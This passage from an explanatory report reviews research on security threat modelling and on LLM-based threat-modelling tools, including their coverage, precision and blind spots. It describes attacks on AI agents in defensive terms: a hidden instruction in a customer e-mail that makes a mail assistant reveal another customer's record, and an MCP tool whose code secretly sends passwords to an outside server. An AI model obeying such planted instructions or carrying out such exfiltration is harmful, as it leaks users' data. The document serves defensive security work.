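which would mean that both teams missed about seven threats. The method assumes that the lists are independent and that every threat is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious threats, which makes the estimate too low. Here the eSTRIDE team also skipped some minor threats on purpose, which makes it too high.

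Only one team used each method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the people. The eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee, and Tuma and colleagues suspect that group dynamics caused some of the differences in how the teams worked. The result is a reason to try ranking assets first when time is short, but it doesn't prove that doing so works better.

### Assumptions that remove threats

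A team can also miss a threat because it has decided not to look for it. For *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected the assumptions that 91 students and five experts wrote down while analysing a service that delivers invoices and payslips. The 96 threat models contained 640 assumptions, or nearly seven each, and about 59% were used to exclude threats. The share was 58% for students and 74% for experts, though five experts are too few for a firm comparison.

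Excluding threats is often sensible because the list would otherwise be unmanageable, but a wrong assumption can remove a real threat without leaving a trace. Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 6.5% of the students' assumptions implausible, and a quarter of the students made at least one of these. One student assumed that delivery reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports reveal who has received or read a document. The researchers called an assumption implausible only in clear cases, so the true share may be higher.

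About 70% of the assumptions stated a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", without saying which threats it affected. If the condition later turns out to be false, nobody knows which threats to reconsider. Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording the affected threats along with the condition. The mail team, for example, should record that its assumption about the internal network ruled out tampering with flow 3, so that anyone who later moves the model elsewhere knows to reconsider that threat.

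Many assumptions contained information that an ordinary data flow diagram has no symbol for, such as existing defences or the network a message travels over. Only 17% concerned attackers' abilities or trust in other parties, and most of those did so indirectly. These assumptions can become false without any change to the system, for instance when attackers acquire better tools.

### How organisations use the results

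Laboratory studies end when the team hands in its list of threats. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to such lists in the workplace in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*. Between August 2022 and February 2023, they interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organisations in sectors such as finance, energy and transport.

Following up on identified threats was a common difficulty. Security staff pursue some severe problems, but follow-up on the rest usually depends on the development team and its other priorities. Penetration testers, whom companies employ to attack their systems, often find problems that an earlier threat model had identified but nobody had fixed. If a team finds 36% of the threats and fixes half of those, 64% remain unknown and another 18% are known but unfixed.

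Penetration tests can also show a team which threats it missed. The interviewees said that a threat model makes such a test easier to prepare, but testers who work only from the model may miss the same threats. A company could let them explore the system before they read the model. Incident responders would be another good source of missed threats. Two interviewees said it was particularly useful to have responders in threat modelling sessions, but responders rarely have time to attend.

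Most interviewees wanted developers to take up threat modelling because they found it useful. Several feared that it would become box-ticking if it were required, and one expected that people would then stop writing things down. Interviewees also valued threat modelling for teaching developers to think about security, which precision and recall do not measure. The sample probably over-represents enthusiasts, because the Dutch cybersecurity agency supplied the first contacts and the researchers asked for people directly involved in threat modelling. Organisations that had tried it and given up were unlikely to be included.

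### What carries over to AI systems

These studies concerned ordinary software, so their exact figures do not apply to the mail assistant or the recruiting agent. Long checklists probably tend to overwhelm people here too, and adding the model's supplier and the system prompt to the diagram makes the list even longer. The advice to rank assets first and to record what each assumption excludes applies to any kind of software.

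Recall is even harder to measure for AI because the reference lists change quickly. ATLAS grew by about half between September 2025 and May 2026. If every ATLAS technique applied to a system, a team that found the same threats both times would have seen its recall fall from 0.30 to about 0.20. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues avoided the problem by counting broad categories instead of threats.

Precision also becomes harder to judge. An expert can often tell from a design whether an unencrypted connection would let someone read the data. But a model may obey a hidden instruction only sometimes, so the team may have to test that threat before calling it valid.

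The STRIDE experiments also scored teams only on attacks, so they don't estimate how many accidents, such as the one with the old refund page, a team would foresee.

To roughly estimate what its analysts miss, a company could have two groups examine its AI system separately and compare their lists of threats. Each group will probably find something the other missed, and a small overlap suggests that many threats remain. But both groups can miss the same threat, so a large overlap doesn't prove that few remain. If nobody in either group has heard of prompt injection, for example, it will be missing from both lists and from any estimate based on them.

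## Do language models make better threat models?

A company with only one group of analysts could use a language model as the second. A large model's training text covers far more attacks, including prompt injection, than most developers have heard of, and the model can read both design documents and diagrams. But it can also quite convincingly describe threats that the system doesn't have. How much it helps depends partly on what the surrounding software gives it to read and what happens to its answers.

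### How three of the tools work

ThreMoLIA comes from the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden, which is testing it with the telecoms company Ericsson. It is meant for applications that contain a language model. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, divide its work into four stages:

1. **Collecting data.** The tool gathers requirements, design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models.
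2. **Retrieval.** It converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the documents closest to the user's request. Its store also holds catalogues such as STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists.
3. **Building the prompt.** It combines standing instructions, the user's request, the retrieved text and a reasoning strategy, such as working step by step.
4. **Checking.** It checks the format of the answer and then tests the contents, partly by comparing answers to related inputs. For example, renaming "customer records" to "client records" on a diagram should not make any threats disappear.

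If the retrieval stage finds the ATLAS entry on indirect prompt injection, the model's prompt includes a description of the attack when it analyses the customer's e-mail on flow 2 of the mail assistant. If the stage retrieves too much, the model may overlook that entry, or the entry may not fit in the prompt. Jedrzejewski and colleagues also warn that language models tend to prefer text written by other language models. A tool that retrieves its own earlier threat models could therefore keep repeating their omissions.

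JPMorgan Chase built Auspex, which uses a chain of prompts instead of retrieval. Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (*Auspex*, 2025) wrote the bank's procedures and its analysts' working habits into the prompts. The user uploads an architecture diagram, and a model describes it in full, condenses the description, picks out the most important features, and then lists the components that the analysis must cover. Each prompt after the first includes all the answers so far, and the user can correct the answers along the way.

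The user then chooses a role for the model, such as cloud security analyst, and the prompt for that role produces a list of threats. Separate prompts label each threat with its STRIDE types and with confidentiality, integrity or availability. A mistake at the start can affect every later step. If the first description of the mail assistant left out the staff member and the user didn't notice, the later prompts would also be missing the approval step.

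*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning and unsafe tool use. Three models that accept images each read a diagram of the system and list threats, and OpenAI's gpt-oss merges the lists. The researchers automatically generated about 1,200 diagrams with the threats already labelled, trained the three models on two-thirds of them and kept the rest for validation and testing. In an example system, one model found only prompt injection before this training, but afterwards it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

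The paper supports its claim of better accuracy with examples like this one and gives no figures for precision or recall. Its training measurements also suggest overfitting, meaning the models had partly memorised their training diagrams. The measure of error was up to three times as high on diagrams held back from training. The prompt for gpt-oss contains the three lists but not the diagram, so gpt-oss can settle disagreements between the image models but can't spot a component that all three missed.

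### Seventy known flaws

The most favourable result for a language model comes from *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, a May 2026 test that compared ThreMoLIA, using OpenAI's GPT-5, with Microsoft's rule-based Threat Modeling Tool. Both analysed two applications that other people had built with deliberate flaws. AzureGoat is a web application on Microsoft's cloud with seven known flaws. VulnBank is a mock bank with 63, ten of them in an AI customer-support feature.

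The tools received the architecture, a data flow diagram and a description of each application, but not the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

| Tool and input | AzureGoat (7 flaws) | VulnBank (63 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, basic design information | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | Not needed | 54 |
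| ThreMoLIA, with more project documentation | Not needed | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results merged | Not needed | 58 |

ThreMoLIA's best results add up to 65 of 70 flaws (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's tool. Microsoft's tool did well on some conventional problems, such as session management, where it covered every flaw. But it missed all ten flaws in the AI feature, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered them all. On the other 60 flaws, ThreMoLIA's best results still covered 55 and Microsoft's tool covered 39, so knowledge of AI attacks explains only part of the difference.

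The total of 65 overstates ThreMoLIA's coverage because it merges two configurations that used extra documentation. With only the basic design information, ThreMoLIA still had a clear lead, covering 53 of the 70 flaws (76%).

The researchers also did not count false positives, which is a more serious problem. A language model removed threats it classified as invented, and the researchers treated the rest as valid, arguing that a system has no maximum number of valid threats. Under that rule, a tool that covers 58 flaws with 60 threats gets the same score as one that covers them with 600. The researchers acknowledge that a tool with high coverage may still produce irrelevant threats.

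ThreMoLIA's developers ran the test themselves, and 90% of the flaws came from VulnBank. Both applications are public, so GPT-5's training data may have included them. The researchers changed the names to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise the designs. Applications built for security practice also tend to contain textbook mistakes, which a language model is particularly likely to identify.

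### Comparisons with experts' lists

Language models did much worse when compared with human analysts. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) took 56 threat models that six tools had produced for two applications with biometric login and compared them with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly by comparison, especially on the threats that experts find. How a tool prompted its model affected the results about as much as the model's reasoning ability did.

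The researchers automated the matching with software that compares the meaning of sentences. It might treat "a customer reads an employee's notes" and "an employee reads a customer's notes" as nearly the same threat, although the two need different defences. It could also fail to match two very different descriptions of the same attack. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but the weakness on expert threats is plausible, because experts are most useful for threats that depend on how a particular system works, and textbooks seldom describe those.

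Language models also performed worse in *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) as the questions became more specific. *ACSE-Eval* gave models the code that defines 100 systems on Amazon's cloud, and compared their answers with threat models by security engineers. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next table gives GPT-4.1's results when it also received the code for a diagram and three worked examples.

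| What the model had to identify | Share of the experts' answers it found |
|---|---|
| STRIDE types | 98.7% |
| Categories in OWASP's general top ten | 90.0% |
| Affected Amazon services | 56.0% |
| ATT&CK techniques | 49.9% |
| CWE weaknesses | 39.1% |

The first figure is much less impressive than it looks, because STRIDE has only six types and the measure ignores wrong answers. A model that named all six every time would score 100%. An engineer who learns only that a system is open to "tampering" doesn't know what to fix. The service and the weakness are more useful, but GPT-4.1 missed 44% of the services and 61% of the weaknesses.

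A prompt that improves one model's results can also worsen another's. The three examples raised GPT-4.1's STRIDE score slightly, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 57.6% to 19.6%. A company that changes the model in its tool should retest its prompts.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet, as single agents and in pairs, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work. As in the study of the publishing system, a strict comparison with the reference list would count any valid threat missing from that list as an error.

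### Does specialist training help?

A company might hope to do better with a model trained on security documents. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) compared four general models from Meta's Llama family with four versions adapted to telecoms or cybersecurity. All were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to assign STRIDE types to six threats against 5G mobile networks, which is easier than finding the threats.

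Six threats and six types make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the correct answer was "yes" for 14 of them. The researchers scored the models mainly by F1, which combines precision and recall, and lowered the score for unusable answers:

F1 = 2 × correct "yes" answers / (2 × correct "yes" answers + wrong "yes" answers + missed "yes" answers)

When each model always chose its most probable next word, a general model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored highest after it had seen some examples. It gave 11 correct and 7 wrong "yes" answers and missed 3 cases where "yes" was correct, so its score was (2 × 11) / (2 × 11 + 7 + 3) = 0.69. The cybersecurity version, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, reached 0.63 at best.

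Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 28 / (28 + 22) = 0.56, and only three of the 26 configurations in this part of the study did better. Six threats are too few to distinguish between similar models, but the results give no reason to expect that specialist training alone will make a model reliable at threat analysis.

Most of the models in these benchmarks date from 2024 or 2025, and the eight small ones were not designed to match the largest, so the low scores may underestimate current models. GPT-5's result on VulnBank suggests this, but nobody has run any one of these tests on both GPT-5 and the older models, so model quality is only one possible explanation for the difference.

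### Who reads the list?

A long list helps only if somebody checks it. In the trial of Auspex, eight experts at JPMorgan Chase each judged the threats that the tool, running on GPT-4-Turbo, had generated for a banking system they had already analysed by hand. They rejected 85 of 246 threats as false positives, so precision was

161 / 246 = 0.65

That is about 31 threats per system, 11 of them wrong. Crossman and colleagues report that the tool takes minutes, while a manual analysis takes weeks or months, so it would save a lot of time even if checking its output took a few hours. But they did not measure recall, because the manual threat models followed no common standard, so the bank doesn't know how many of its experts' own threats the tool missed. The experts had also volunteered for the trial, so they may have been more sympathetic to the tool than their colleagues.

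The trial also contains a possible sign of false confidence. The experts could correct the STRIDE label on every threat, but on seven of the eight systems they changed none. The labels may all have been right, or the experts may have accepted them because people tend to accept an answer already in front of them. Asking a second group to label the threats without seeing the tool's answers would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The same tendency could affect the list of threats, since an expert who starts with 31 may not look hard for more.

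The blog post *threat modeling with llms* gives a small example of the trade-off between coverage and false alarms. It reports a test of its authors' own tool, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, on one Amazon cloud application. The full version had a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.46. A simpler version, which only generated background information and asked questions, had a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.75. These recall values match six and three out of seven, so the reference list probably contained very few threats and the exact figures mean little. Still, a team could reasonably prefer the full version, since dismissing a false threat takes minutes and missing a real one can be expensive.

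That preference becomes harder to defend as the output grows. Amazon's ThreatForest reads an application's source code and builds an attack tree for each threat. In *ThreatForest*, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) report an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application across seven applications. At two minutes per step, a reviewer would need eight hours for one application. A single prompt to the same model produced items of equal or better quality, but the full system covered more. Language models did most of the scoring, so the quality ratings may reflect some of the same judgements that produced the output.

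The wording of a threat also affects how long it takes to check. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti) suggests that a description should identify the design flaw, propose a remedy, explain why the threat matters and refer to the actual system. For example, "An attacker may exploit poor input validation" would fit almost any product, but with "An e-mail on flow 2 can make the model look up another customer's record", the mail team knows where to look and what to test.

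### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Running a model twice is cheap, and it does find more. On VulnBank, ThreMoLIA's two configurations with extra documentation covered 54 and 52 flaws separately and 58 together. If the merged result simply pools the two, 48 flaws were in both. The calculation that biologists use for fish then gives

estimated total = 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5

VulnBank has 63 known flaws, so five were still missing, but a team that relied on this estimate would think it had found practically all of them. The estimate is too low because the two lists were not independent. A model that reads much the same material twice tends to miss the same flaws both times.

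Clarity, a Microsoft tool, uses several AI reviewers to examine a design before any code exists. Reviewers with different instructions may find different problems. For example, one might look for privacy risks and another for ways the product could fail without an attacker. But if every reviewer runs on the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that the design is sound. An employee who handles refund complaints might contribute more than another AI reviewer.

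Even reviewers based on different models will miss the same threats if they all read the same incomplete description. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent's tool that delivers a weather forecast, as its description promises, but whose code also reads a file of passwords and sends the contents to an outside server. A human or AI analyst who sees only the description has no reason to suspect this. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that the description and code of MCP tools disagree in 10% to 13% of cases, sometimes through carelessness and sometimes through malice.

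The program ACaM analyses the code of an agent and its tools. Conventional software first traces where data can go, and a language model then interprets what the code alone doesn't settle, such as whether a condition is really a permission check. The model cannot override facts the conventional analysis has established. ACaM can therefore find leaks that involve several tools, such as when one tool stores a password and another sends the stored data elsewhere.

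Santra and colleagues planted such chains in agents and scored how well different methods reconstructed them. ACaM scored 0.980, compared with 0.903 for the best method using only a language model and at most 0.342 for conventional analysis alone. Most of the improvement over conventional analysis therefore came from adding a language model, and grounding the model in the code added a smaller amount. ACaM also found 123 paths to running code or exposing credentials in 43 unmodified agents, and the researchers checked by hand that each path existed.

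ACaM needs Python source code, so it can't replace a review of the design. It also can't analyze the internals of a remote service whose code is unavailable. A team could review the design first and use a program like this later to check whether the finished tools do more than the diagram shows.

### From a finding to a test

Another Microsoft tool, RAMPART, turns findings into repeatable tests. The mail team's most serious finding was that a hidden instruction might make the assistant reveal another customer's record. To test for this, the team could send an e-mail containing such an instruction to a copy of the assistant that holds only invented customer records. The test fails if one customer's data appears in a reply to another. The team can rerun the test whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the permissions.

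A single run isn't enough. If the model obeys the instruction in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, one run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Sixty runs will detect it with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95

Tests like this can confirm real threats and expose false ones, which makes a long list of threats easier to deal with. They also help catch known failures if they return. But a test built from a finding covers only what a person or model has already identified. If nobody had listed the old refund page, the system could pass every test without anyone discovering it.

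### Fewer failures, or only more threats?

These evaluations measured the flaws covered, the resemblance to experts' lists, or what reviewers thought of the output. None followed products after release to see whether those analysed with a language model had fewer incidents. The wider literature adds little. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a review published in November, found three studies of planning and threat modelling among the 21 it analysed. It concluded that the evidence comes from particular fields and fairly limited tests.

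A company with many products could collect better evidence by randomly assigning them to threat modelling with or without a language model, giving both groups the same total hours, and comparing what penetration testers and incident responders find later. The hours need to include checking the language model's output, since otherwise its longer list of threats would seem to take no extra work.

Until somebody does this, the safest way to use a language model is for the analysts to write their own list first and then compare it with the model's. This saves less time, but the model's list can't discourage them from looking for threats themselves. The VulnBank result suggests that the model will often add threats to theirs, particularly if they know little about attacks on AI. The comparisons with experts suggest that the analysts will also list threats that the model missed.
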